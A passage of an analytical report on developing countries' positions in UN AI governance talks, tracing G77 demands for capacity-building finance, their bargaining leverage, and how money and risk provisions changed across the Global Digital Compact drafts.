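The G77 then put more emphasis on money. In September 2025 it welcomed a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building, and asked for "affordable and sustainable financing" alongside technology transfer and access to data. In their *Ministerial Declaration* that month, the group's foreign ministers still asked for technology on "concessional and preferential terms". But the group's diplomats stopped using "preferential" in their statements on AI, and by May 2026 they were asking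 for transfer on "fair and equitable terms", which a company could claim to offer already.

Developing countries made more specific requests during the preparations for the Geneva dialogue. In April 2026 the G77 pointed out that the draft programme did not mention the Global Fund on AI, a proposed fund for capacity building. It wanted the dialogue to discuss the energy and water that data centres consume, and the minerals for AI hardware, which "often originate in the Global South". It also asked what had happened to the travel support for delegates that the Assembly had provided for in resolution 79/325. Travel support was by far the cheapest of these requests, and Zambia was still complaining about the same kind of expense seven months later.

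The G77 made the longest list of requests on 8 May. It asked for better access to data, computing power, digital public goods and "foundational models", the large general-purpose systems that other developers adapt. It wanted the funding to be "adequate, predictable and accessible". The group also warned that measures restricting the flow of technology could widen the gap between countries.

Speaking for the G77 in Geneva in July, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said capacity building should become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation". By this the group meant lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators instead of isolated training courses. It also wanted financing to be "an integral component" of global AI governance. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries' governments run together, also called AI "first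 and foremost" a development issue in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

The July statement was in some respects more modest than the one in May. The group no longer asked for access to foundation models or complained about restrictions on technology. Its only request on funding was to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation. In 2024 the group had objected to "voluntary" as a caveat on technology transfer, but it now used the word for finance.

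By seeking to make capacity building a permanent pillar of AI governance, the G77 was trying to keep its main request out of the bargaining. Developing countries wouldn't have to make concessions on other issues to get it, and donors couldn't easily take it away. A donor can offer a fund in exchange for a safety norm only if the recipients don't think they are already owed the fund.

Its members also have much larger bills. In their 2025 declaration, the ministers put developing countries' payments on foreign debt at $1.4 trillion a year, about seven times what they receive in aid. A finance minister would probably concede more for slightly better terms on that debt than for a generous AI training programme. Rich governments could therefore offer better debt terms instead of processors in exchange for agreement on frontier risk.

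### Demands without a condition

The G77 usually asks for two things together without making its acceptance of one conditional on getting the other. In 2023 it supported exploring norms for AI "while also recognizing the need for assistance in capacity building". In its comments on the zero draft, it warned that without finance and technology it would be "challenging" for developing countries to reach the Compact's goals, but it did not threaten to reject them.

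The G77 came closer to drawing a red line on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The group, which Kenya had represented through eight months of negotiation, said that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities", above all capacity building. In the next paragraph of its statement, it joined the consensus. It may have set harder conditions in private and had them met, in which case it had no need to repeat them in public. But it could not enforce a red line after accepting the deal, so the remark was at most a warning for the next negotiation.

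In 2026 the G77 adopted firmer wording. In January it said that discussions on AI governance "must be accompanied by" adequate financing, capacity building and technology transfer. In July it endorsed human oversight, transparency and safeguards against bias, then added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could implement them. No other statement ties safety to aid as closely. The group did not say what would happen if the support never came. The ozone treaty has a formal procedure for countries to report that they lack help, whereas a government that ignored the AI principles for that reason could cite only a speech.

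The G77 was firmer about participation than about money. In May 2026 it said that any approach that excludes the majority of the world's population is "neither sustainable nor acceptable". Participation was therefore the demand it came closest to treating as a condition. Rich countries could meet that demand at very little financial cost, though they would give up some control.

The group also wants some of the rules that it would supposedly need payment to accept. In the same speech, it said, "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." Most AI developers that such rules would bind are in other countries, so the burden on its own members would be light. The group named bias, exclusion, surveillance and manipulation as dangers, but did not mention weapons or loss of control in any of the dozen statements. A government that wants a norm on frontier risk may therefore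 have to persuade the group, with money or by other means, that the subject is worth its time.

### What they could withhold

The UN politics analyst Surasky wrote in 2024 that the technology giants need the consumers, data and energy of G77 countries, and that those countries should decide soon what they expect in return because "later, it will be too late to complain". The table shows who holds each kind of leverage and whether withholding it would affect the owner of a frontier model.

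| Leverage | Main holders | Could they withhold it together? | Would a frontier developer feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | All 134 members | Yes, but they rarely agree on AI | Hardly |
| Legitimacy | The whole group | Yes | Hardly |
| Delay | The group, and sometimes a single state | Yes | It might be glad of the delay |
| Markets and users | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria | Very unlikely | Yes, especially in India |
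| Data | Each government, for records not yet online | Unlikely | A little |
| Minerals | DR Congo, South Africa, Indonesia, Chile | A few producers could | Slowly and indirectly |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Brazil | No, because they compete for investors | Yes, especially in the Gulf |

The G77 could win any vote in the Assembly if its members voted together, but the committee vote of November 2026 shows that they are far from united. Two of the draft's sponsors, Russia and Belarus, are not members, so at most 77 of the 79 votes in favour can have come from the G77. At least 57 of its 134 members therefore abstained, voted no or did not take part.

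Legitimacy is easier to withhold, since a government only has to decline to endorse something. In the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the ministers claimed to represent two thirds of the world's nations and "of all humanity". Nobody can plausibly call a safety norm universal if those countries reject it. But this matters only to governments that want a universal norm, and the United States does not seem to be one of them now.

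The group can also delay negotiations. In April 2024 it asked to postpone the first reading of the zero draft, planned for 12 April, because its members needed time to consult their capitals about a long, technical text. This was a reasonable request for a mission with a handful of diplomats, but a deliberate stall would look much the same to outsiders. Either kind of delay hurts governments that want rules soon and gives developers that would rather have no rules more time without them.

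Markets are worth more to companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2025 that India was the company's second-largest market by number of users. The Indian government could put pressure on OpenAI by restricting its products, but that would also take a popular tool away from Indian students and programmers. A joint boycott would require dozens of governments to impose restrictions at once, and any of them could benefit by staying out and offering the company a friendlier place to do business.

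Withholding data gives developing countries limited leverage. The South Centre complained that these countries risk becoming dependent on foreign systems, including ones trained on their own national data. Governments can't withhold data that companies already have. They still control hospital records, court archives and recordings of languages with little written material. Companies would like these for building local products, but they can train a frontier model without them.

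The clearest case of a developing country withholding something involves minerals. In February 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, suspended exports, and later replaced the ban with quotas. Prices more than doubled within the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and much of the Congolese supply passes through Chinese mining companies and refineries, so the restrictions would have little effect on an AI company in California. Producers also mostly want industrial benefits in return, such as refineries, which they could get without any agreement on AI risk. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the Assembly in September 2026, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, connected AI to Africa's minerals and to the need to process more of them on the continent.

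China has used minerals more effectively because it refines most of the world's rare earths. After it tightened its export rules in 2025, the United States agreed to suspend an expansion of its own export controls, and China suspended some of its restrictions in return. The two governments negotiated this exchange over access to technology outside the UN, and it did little for the countries on whose behalf China speaks at the G77.

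AI developers probably need electricity and land more than anything else that developing countries can offer. The Gulf states have both, as well as plenty of capital. In 2025 the United States authorised sales of advanced processors to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia after direct talks. These two countries got what the G77 has been requesting for years, without waiting for a UN resolution. Other governments compete for data centres with tax breaks and cheap power, so they seem unlikely to withhold sites together.

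Civil society groups from developing countries have argued that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The figure measures capacity by owner, and some of these data centres are in developing countries, where the host government can tax, inspect or switch them off. The government would have to weigh that against the likelihood that the company builds its next data centre elsewhere.

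As a group, the G77 can withhold votes and endorsements and delay negotiations, but this mostly affects other governments. The few things AI developers would miss, such as India's market or Abu Dhabi's electricity, belong to individual countries, which have strong reasons to trade them for their own benefit. To bargain over safety at the UN, the G77 would need India or the United Arab Emirates to let it use these resources as leverage for the whole group, and neither country has shown much interest in that.

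### Who wants what

India wants to develop its own AI, and it is preparing to supply capacity building as well as ask for it. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models, and said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the global South, as Jahangir and Hendrix report. Hosting has also brought India diplomatic credit. At its global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration without concrete commitments, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). In September 2025, India chaired a meeting of foreign ministers from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, who wanted AI governance under the UN that takes account of national policies and sovereignty, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive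 global AI governance* (2025).

Brazil has similar ambitions, and in 2024 announced a plan to invest about 23 billion reais in AI over four years. The United Arab Emirates has gone further in building data centres and seeking closer ties with rich countries. The head of its telecoms regulator and France's AI envoy co-chaired an AI governance meeting in Geneva in July 2025 (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*).

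The least developed countries have more basic needs. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and DR Congo warned in September 2026 that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Bangladesh asked for skills and affordable technology, and DR Congo backed the proposed capacity-building fund. DR Congo's foreign minister objected to standards that developing countries had not helped write, and said these countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

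Small islands tend to emphasise procedure. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology affecting every state needs rules that every state has had the chance to shape. For a country of fewer than 300,000 people, a vote equal to America's is a great asset, and a place in the negotiations may be worth more than a training course. Small states sometimes speak separately from the G77. In April 2024 Singapore, on their behalf, said it was "encouraged" by the zero draft, according to Global Policy UN Watch's *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Zero Draft* (2024). The G77 found the same draft's wording on technology transfer unacceptable.

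These differences complicate any exchange of aid for safety. The countries that would benefit most from a fund, such as DR Congo and Bangladesh, have no developers near the frontier, while the members that might host one in a few years, such as India and the Emirates, can raise their own money. A fund could therefore win agreement from most of the G77 without influencing the members that matter most for frontier risk.

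Developing countries also disagree about whether to fear AI. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan took calls to slow frontier development seriously, but did not want a slowdown to let a few countries or companies control access. Nigeria's objection would be hard to settle with compensation, because it was not asking for any. Negotiators could more easily meet Pakistan's concern by guaranteeing access in exchange for its support for a slower pace.

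Argentina's views are closest to Washington's. President Javier Milei promised not to "regulate preemptively" and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that use AI agents. He disagrees with most of the G77 about what role governments should play in AI, and more aid would not change that.

Closeness to China is harder to measure. The prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended China's AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), but Thailand is also an American treaty ally. At the UN, China and Zambia lead a Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity building. In May, Fu told its members that global governance must keep pace with the technology (*Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). Zambia abstained on the Russian draft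 in November, so its shared interest with China in capacity building did not determine its position on a text about who should govern AI.

### Can bystanders shape an agreement on catastrophic risk?

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) objected to the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing a global catastrophe from AI. The three researchers are connected to the ILINA Program, an African organisation that studies AI risk. They argued that some developing countries can also have influence, mainly India and Singapore, along with coalitions that might form around particular issues.

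Their technical argument was that a country matters if it meets any of three conditions, each of which depended on how companies would go on building AI. The first is that its territory contains computers that can train a dangerous model. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and four of them were on a list of the world's 500 fastest. The second is that developers rely on its workers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. The third is that local programmers can fine-tune a published model, meaning train it further, into something more dangerous. Indian developers contributed 24.2 per cent of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14 per cent for Americans, according to figures cited for this point.

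Three years later, these claims have held up unevenly. Public supercomputers have fallen far behind companies' own clusters. Developers now get much of their feedback from other AI models and from tasks that a computer can check, and a company can move the remaining human work to another country. The point about fine-tuning has held up best, because developers still publish capable models, and the laws of the country where a model was trained offer little protection once someone has downloaded it.

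Abungu and colleagues also argued from history, crediting developing countries with making the Non-Proliferation Treaty less one-sided by pressing for changes at its review conferences. In the climate negotiations, developing countries had secured the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries and larger historical polluters should do more. Abungu and colleagues also gave great weight to narratives, the stories that governments use to explain a problem. Developing countries had argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth and that public health should come before patents, and both arguments affected international rules.

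This history shows that developing countries can influence an agreement, but they used much of that influence to lighten their own duties. Differentiated responsibilities may be fair, and there might have been no climate treaty without them, but they are still a way of dividing a burden. A similar principle for AI could leave some countries with weak rules on the models their developers modify. India was central to the Paris climate talks partly because it was the world's third-largest emitter, and it has no comparable share of frontier AI.

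The paper itself raised this risk, asking what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. Shettima's speech three years later was close to that position.

A stronger objection is that governments that want rules on frontier AI have begun to make them without everyone else. Jahangir and Hendrix note that Finland and Norway launched a call in September 2026, supported by 22 leaders, for testing before release and independent evaluation of frontier models. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Joris de Mooij described this kind of coalition as one of three tracks. The second was a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the third was the UN's universal process, where the other efforts "might eventually meet". If the two governments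 whose companies build the most capable models can agree between themselves, the G77 will not stop them by refusing to endorse the result.

That objection is convincing for the training of frontier models, but much less so for models that have already spread. Washington and Beijing could agree on strict tests for new systems and still have no control over what a group in a third country does with a published model. Catching misuse would require local police and regulators who understand the technology. The authors proposed that governments require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks, and to get official approval before releasing the riskiest versions. They conceded that this requires well-resourced agencies, which most developing countries lack, although India and Singapore had managed to build such agencies for tax enforcement when they cared enough.

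In this case capacity building would be a safety measure in its own right. Funding a regulator in Kenya or Bangladesh would be worthwhile even if the country promised nothing in return and didn't change its vote at the UN, as long as the regulator used its new staff to examine dangerous models and had the legal power to act on what it found.

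## Money and risk in the drafts of the Global Digital Compact

The negotiations on the Global Digital Compact are the best place to look for a trade between money and rules on risk, because all the drafts became public, some of them through leaks. The Swedish and Zambian co-facilitators produced five versions between April and August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted a slightly different sixth version in September. If governments traded concessions on money for concessions on risk, changes in the paragraphs on money should coincide with changes in the paragraphs on risk. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, which has to be learned from speeches, meeting reports and hearsay.

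### Six versions of the AI section

Both demands were already near their strongest in the zero draft, which the United Nations published on 1 April. In it, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and other emerging technologies. The fund would pay for data sets, training and enough computing power to run existing models on local data. It was meant to launch in 2025 with $100 million in voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropies. Split evenly among the G77's 134 members, that would have been about $750,000 each, enough for courses and some data sets but not for much computing power.

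On risk, the co-facilitators proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months, give early warning where necessary and help develop common methods of assessment. An annual dialogue would include the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and a few other countries had recently founded to test advanced models. One of the dialogue's tasks would be to promote AI safety standards.

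| Text | Money for AI | Means of implementation and technology transfer | Scientific panel | Dialogue and standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Global Fund with a $100 million target for 2025 | Transfer "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" | Six-monthly reports, early warning, common assessment methods | Annual dialogue with AI safety institutes; safety standards |
| Rev. 1, 15 May | Fund with an "initial amount" of $100 million | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Reports at no set interval; common methods; mitigation measures | Annual contact group of AI safety officials; safety standards |
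| Rev. 2, 26 June | Fund with no sum or launch date | Same, plus a need for "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means | Annual reports on impact and risk | Annual dialogue of member states on "emerging best practices"; safety standards |
| Rev. 3, 11 July | No fund; an invitation to develop financing options | No sentence on adequate means; a new principle on providing means | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity; no set interval | Dialogue at no set interval; best practices in place of safety standards |
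| Rev. 4, 27 August | A request for voluntary options that take account of proposals for a fund | As in rev. 3 | As in rev. 3 | As in rev. 3, but with no link to the panel's work |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in rev. 4 | As in rev. 4 | As in rev. 4 | As in rev. 4 |

In rev. 1, dated 15 May, the co-facilitators made the funding paragraphs slightly firmer. They changed the description of the $100 million from a "target amount" to an "initial amount". They also seem to have removed "voluntary", which the G77 had called unacceptable six weeks earlier, from the wording on technology transfer, but they kept "on mutually agreed terms".

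The risk paragraphs became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The panel no longer had to report twice a year or give early warning, but it would now contribute to "mitigation measures", meaning ways of reducing the risks it found. An annual contact group of government officials responsible for AI safety replaced the dialogue. This was probably the best format in any of the drafts for addressing frontier risk, because at least some participants would have known how to test a model.

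The co-facilitators then cut back the provisions on both money and risk in rev. 2, which the United Nations dated 26 June. They removed the fund's sum and launch date, and required the Secretary-General only to consult possible donors and report on progress within twelve months. They also removed the panel's work on common methods and mitigation, and turned the contact group back into a dialogue in which member states would share "emerging best practices". Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists another small change, from promoting "scientific consensus" on AI to promoting "scientific understanding", which doesn't require scientists to agree on how dangerous AI is.

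The same draft also added general wording, so each side lost something specific but gained a broader phrase. The co-facilitators added open AI models, open training data and high-performance computing to the paragraphs on capacity building, and put the word "affordable" before computing resources. Near the start, they wrote that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". On risk, they added a commitment to transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

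By 11 July, the co-facilitators had dropped the fund and, in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". They also deleted the sentence on adequate and predictable means, and instead added means of implementation to the Compact's list of principles. In April, the G77 had asked for means of implementation to run through every part of the text. The group got its principle, but with the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which it had rejected.

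The biggest weakening of the commitments on risk came in the same draft. Until then, governments were to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". Now they would support compatible approaches "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding". The draft also dropped the panel's annual reports and the dialogue's annual meetings. It kept a request for technical standards bodies to develop AI standards that uphold safety, and it slightly strengthened safety in the list of principles, where a responsible approach to AI now covered every stage of a system's life, including evaluation and testing. The stages listed match those in the American-led resolution of March 2024, so the co-facilitators probably borrowed agreed language.

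Rev. 4 was a mixed result for countries that wanted money. According to Surasky, who compared it with rev. 3, the co-facilitators now "requested" financing options from the Secretary-General instead of inviting them. They also told him to take account of proposals for a Global Fund from his High-level Advisory Body, a group of experts that had not yet published its final report. But they added the word "voluntary", required him to consult potential contributors, and dropped the phrase "especially in developing countries" from the sentence on investment. On risk, their only substantive change was to remove a line allowing the panel's findings to inform the dialogue.

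The adopted text has the same AI paragraphs. Davies (2024) wrote in Euronews that the Compact commits the world's key players "to discussing how to govern AI", which is roughly accurate.

None of the six versions contained a norm on frontier risk. At most, the drafts provided for a panel that might have identified a dangerous kind of model and suggested a response. No version provided for binding tests before a model's release, so a government that wanted them had no reason to offer much money for the Compact's wording.

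### Who wanted the changes

The co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), they had tried throughout to balance promoting the benefits of digital technology with reducing its risks, and had drawn on the March resolution, the advisory body's work and submissions from governments and others. They had included paragraphs on both benefits and risks before anyone began negotiating over the text, so neither side had to trade with the other to get its first paragraphs.

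Uganda replied for the G77. Besides complaining about technology transfer, the group said of the section on AI, which included the panel with its six-monthly reports and early warning, that "the proposals in the draft are a good basis". In the next sentence, it called capacity building and technology transfer "crucial" but did not make its approval depend on them. It had more reservations about the many new proposals for reviewing the Compact, which it wanted to examine further. It also insisted that any review respect national sovereignty.

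Other delegations in the meeting worried about duplicating existing bodies. Some asked what value a Global Fund would add and what it would cost. Digital Watch's summary does not name the delegations, but a prospective donor would ask these questions.

South Centre's later *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) is more explicit about who resisted. In it, Aishwarya Narayanan, who was working with a UN trade body's New York office at the time of the summit, reports "strong pushback from the developed countries" against new UN mechanisms, including those the advisory body had recommended. These included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund. Developing countries wanted governments to make the decisions, with the UN at the centre, while developed countries preferred a system in which companies, experts and civil society also take part.

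Rich countries were reluctant to create UN bodies that might work on AI risk, while developing countries wanted the UN to have a leading role in AI governance. This was partly the reverse of what a trade would require, in which rich countries would seek rules on risk and developing countries would want something in return for agreeing to them. One reason may be that rich countries could work on risk outside the UN. Britain had held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, South Korea held the second in May 2024, and the AI safety institutes were starting to work with each other directly. These governments might have found a strong UN panel useful, but they didn't depend on one.

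The G77 may nevertheless have weakened one of the risk proposals without meaning to. In 2024 very few developing countries had a safety institute or a senior official in charge of AI safety, so a contact group of these institutes and officials would at first have represented mostly rich countries. The G77 had asked for "inclusive and equal participation by all countries", and rev. 2 provided this by replacing the contact group with a dialogue of member states. If the contact group was dropped because of a dispute about membership, a fund to help more countries set up safety institutes might have saved it. None of the drafts linked funding to the contact group in this way.

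The negotiations also involved more than two camps. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) describes clashes between the United States and China, and between both of them and a European Union more inclined to restrict technology. It also describes developing countries that wanted to treat AI as a global good but disagreed among themselves. Surasky's account of these positions is second-hand, and he mixes up which of the two 2024 AI resolutions was closer to Washington and which to Beijing. His comparisons of the drafts are more dependable because anyone can check them.

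### Does the record fit a trade?

From May to July, the paragraphs on money and the paragraphs on risk both got weaker. If developing countries had been offering their support for rules on risk in exchange for money, the wording on risk should have become firmer whenever donors conceded something on money. Rev. 1 comes closest to this pattern, because it made the fund's $100 million a little more certain and gave the panel a role in mitigation. But it also removed the panel's early warnings and six-monthly reports.

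A trade that broke down would leave a different pattern. Once donors had withdrawn the money, recipients might have withdrawn their support for safety wording, so both would have disappeared at about the same time. The fund and the safety standards did both disappear in rev. 3, which is the best evidence in the drafts for a link between money and risk. But the panel had already lost most of its substance in rev. 2, when the fund was still in the text, and when the money paragraph recovered slightly in August, the risk paragraphs did not. Retaliation would also have been an odd choice for the G77, because it would have weakened UN bodies that the G77 itself wanted.

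The two sides may also have agreed to drop both demands, with donors giving up safety standards to get rid of the fund. That would be a trade only if the same governments cared about the standards and disliked the fund. A government that disliked both, perhaps because it wanted the UN to do less on AI generally, could have opposed both without trading anything. Narayanan's account of the resistance to new mechanisms makes opposition to both more likely than a trade.

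Unlike the ozone treaty, the AI section of the co-facilitators' drafts made nothing conditional on financial help. The closest equivalent was the sentence in rev. 2 on adequate, sufficient and predictable means, which linked money to closing digital divides rather than to risk and stayed in the text for about two weeks.

A smaller deal, in which each side accepts the other's vague wording, fits the drafts better. Rev. 2 added both affordable computing and robust human oversight to the AI section, and both stayed in the final text. Governments could have agreed to trade these phrases while giving up very little, but the co-facilitators would have produced the same text without a deal if nobody had objected to either phrase.

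### Why governments broke silence

The broken silences are evidence of what governments cared about enough to hold up the whole Compact, though some governments may have objected mainly to gain time. The co-facilitators sent out rev. 3 on Friday, 12 July, according to Surasky. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) gives the deadline for objections as 3 p.m. the following Tuesday, which left governments a weekend and less than two working days to study 76 paragraphs.

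Surasky's list of objectors also includes both recipients and donors: the G77, the European Union, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. As far as he could learn, the most serious complaints concerned internet governance, the arrangements for AI governance and the system for monitoring the Compact. The paragraphs he lists as disputed in the AI section cover the panel and the dialogue, but not capacity building or finance. His list of disputed paragraphs can't be complete, though, because the co-facilitators rewrote the finance paragraph in the next draft.

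That rewriting looks like an ordinary compromise about money. Countries that wanted a fund got a stronger request and a mention of the fund by name. Likely donors got the word "voluntary", a right to be consulted and an assurance that anything new would complement existing UN funding. Both sides made their concessions within one paragraph, and none depended on changes to the paragraphs on risk.

Governments changed much more of the wording on the internet. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by the DNS Research Federation, is subtitled "bartering for the Internet's future, behind closed doors". The main dispute was over how far the Compact should rely on the process that began at the UN information society summits in Geneva (2003) and Tunis (2005). That process gave companies and civil society a role through the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting without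 decision-making powers. In revision 4, the co-facilitators brought back "enhanced cooperation", a term from the Tunis summit that internet experts distrust because governments could use it to justify new intergovernmental bodies. They also weakened the wording on internet shutdowns by removing the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. The analysis shows that governments bargained hard over the internet provisions, but it leaves AI to other experts, so it can't show that they bargained less over AI.

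The second silence period was even shorter. The co-facilitators circulated rev. 4 on 27 August, and the deadline was 3 p.m. on 29 August, according to a message on the ICANN mailing list. Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India objected. Five of the six belong to the G77, but the group itself did not object this time, which suggests that most developing countries could accept voluntary financing.

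The six states challenged more than twenty paragraphs between them. Several were in the AI section, including the ones on the panel and dialogue and the one on finance. Surasky concluded that the main concerns were political and that finance was not a significant obstacle. An advocate of the trade theory could still argue that these countries were holding the panel back to get more money. Surasky does not record which state objected to which paragraph, so we can't tell from the objections alone whether they were.

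The final text, which the co-facilitators sent to the Assembly's president on 9 September, supports him. Surasky compared it with the previous version and found only one substantive change. It kept the promise to refrain from internet shutdowns but dropped the requirement that any other restrictions on access and expression comply with international law. The AI paragraphs were unchanged, so if the objectors had been blocking the panel to get money, they stopped without getting any.

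Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that close observers feared failure until the end. The crisis came on the morning of the summit and concerned sovereignty. Russia's amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored it, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. India and Venezuela, which had objected to rev. 4, were not among the sponsors.

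Russia and Argentina then dissociated themselves from the Compact. *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, published by the American think tank CEPA, treats the outcome as a Western victory because human rights law remained a core principle. That seems a little generous given what happened to the wording on shutdowns. Still, the article judges who won by control over the internet rather than by funding. Argentina's departure also had nothing to do with a shortage of funds for developing countries, since its government wanted the UN to do less.

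### Common ground, a hidden package or other business

The simplest explanation for the disappearing commitments is that governments kept only those nobody objected to. Targets unrelated to AI disappeared at about the same time. Rev. 1 set targets of internet speeds of at least 10 megabits per second everywhere, basic digital skills for at least 80 per cent of people, and entry-level broadband priced below 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent. The co-facilitators dropped the speed target in rev. 2 and the figures for skills and prices in rev. 3. Rev. 3 still included a goal of raising financing for development data by 50 per cent, but the adopted text does not.

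Governments were probably removing numbers and deadlines that someone could later hold against them, rather than trading rural broadband speeds for AI safety. The $100 million and the six-monthly reports were vulnerable to removal for the same reason. Governments still aim to increase the data available for tracking development goals by 50 per cent, but that is a promise to collect statistics and doesn't specify how much anyone will pay.

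This explanation also fits the growth in general wording. A delegate who gives up a sum of money needs something else to report to the capital, such as "affordable compute resources", and one who loses safety standards can report a commitment to human oversight, so the text gets longer while the obligations get weaker. The explanation accounts less well for rev. 4, which brought back the Global Fund by name. Somebody must have pushed for that, so governments weren't just deleting whatever anyone disliked.

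Governments may still have made a hidden package deal. Narayanan writes that financing was a key point throughout the negotiations. Surasky did not consider it a great obstacle, but was judging the objections to rev. 4, and governments may have settled most of their differences over money by then. If so, they did it in July and August, when no outsiders were present. If developing countries accepted weaker financing in exchange for something else, the most likely candidates are the UN panel and dialogue, because rich countries had resisted new UN bodies, yet these two survived when the fund did not.

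In this trade, developing countries would have given up money in exchange for the UN's role in AI governance. This is a guess, and the timing fits only loosely, because governments weakened the panel while they were removing the fund. Still, it is more consistent with what the two sides said they wanted than the usual account, in which the South agrees to safety measures in return for aid from the North.

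How states later used the Compact is weak evidence against a carefully negotiated package deal. Within months, member states were uncomfortable repeating its language in new resolutions, especially in the Second Committee, according to the South Centre brief. A government that had made real sacrifices for a paragraph would normally insist on using it again. The evidence is weak because the reluctant states may have been the ones that had given something up.

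In the last two months, governments bargained visibly over internet governance, human rights and sovereignty. After reading rev. 4, Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a group that promotes an open internet, wrote that "kicking the can down the road seems the best compromise for now". He meant contentious topics in general, but the description also fits AI. Governments left the panel's terms of reference to new negotiations in the Assembly's next session, and the financing options to a report in the same session. They postponed both without making either depend on the other.

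The drafts therefore support a combination of two explanations, that governments reduced the provisions on AI money and AI risk to what nearly everyone could accept, mostly by July, and that they saved their hardest bargaining for other subjects. They may also have exchanged vague phrases. They almost certainly did not trade money for firmer rules on risk, because by September there was neither a fund nor a firmer rule.

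### Who was supposed to pay

Critics from developing countries raised the more basic objection that the Compact leaves development to the market. The South Centre (2024) made this argument about the zero draft, in which the co-facilitators had described access to digital technology, including technology transfer, as the way to open the digital economy to every society. The think tank argued that this "glosses over the unequal distribution of innovation capabilities". A country may get affordable access to a foreign model and still be only a customer, while the research, profits and control stay abroad.

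The final text is open to the same criticism. The sentence about access survived, and the financing paragraph relied more on business with each revision. In May the co-facilitators encouraged public and private investment in AI capacity building. By July they were stressing "the private sector and philanthropy". CCIA, an association of technology companies, found several positive elements in the final text, including talks on moving data across borders. The Compact does not impose a duty to transfer technology, which CCIA's members had less reason to welcome.

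Wainaina and Marani (2024), in *A New Era in Digital Governance*, took a more favourable view, judging the final version a significant step forward. In April they had asked governments to focus on closing the digital divide and filling the gaps in global governance, particularly on AI. A good deal in the text supports their view. Governments recognise that developing countries can't take a fair part in the digital economy while a few companies and countries hold most of the technology and market power. Governments also call on one another to make digital projects part of development aid and to increase funding for them, and they agreed to create the first UN bodies on AI in which every country would have a say.

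The critics also tend to exaggerate the effect of removing the fund. No draft required any government to pay. Contributions to the fund were voluntary even in the zero draft, and companies were among the expected donors from the beginning. Developing countries did lose a target sum and a deadline, which they could have cited if the money did not arrive, and an institution whose staff would have worked to raise it.

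The critics have the better argument about who pays. By making business and philanthropy the main source of funds, governments also made a bargain harder, because they left themselves with little to trade. Wealthy governments can exchange their own aid budgets for wording on risk, but they can't offer money that belongs to a foundation or a chip manufacturer. Neither of these has a vote in the General Assembly or much reason to care how a paragraph on safety standards turns out.

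## General Assembly votes on AI from 2024 to 2026

Besides adopting the Compact, the General Assembly and its Second Committee took six decisions on AI between March 2024 and November 2026 that bear on the supposed bargain. These decisions help check the evidence from the Compact's drafts, because a government that disliked the Compact's AI paragraphs could hardly reject the whole Pact for the Future over them, but it could easily withhold support from a short text about AI alone.

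For two years, texts that promised capacity building attracted wide support, as one would expect if capacity building wins votes. Then Russia put forward a draft that it described as serving developing countries, and only 79 states voted for it.

| Decision | Who led it | Result | Capacity building | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
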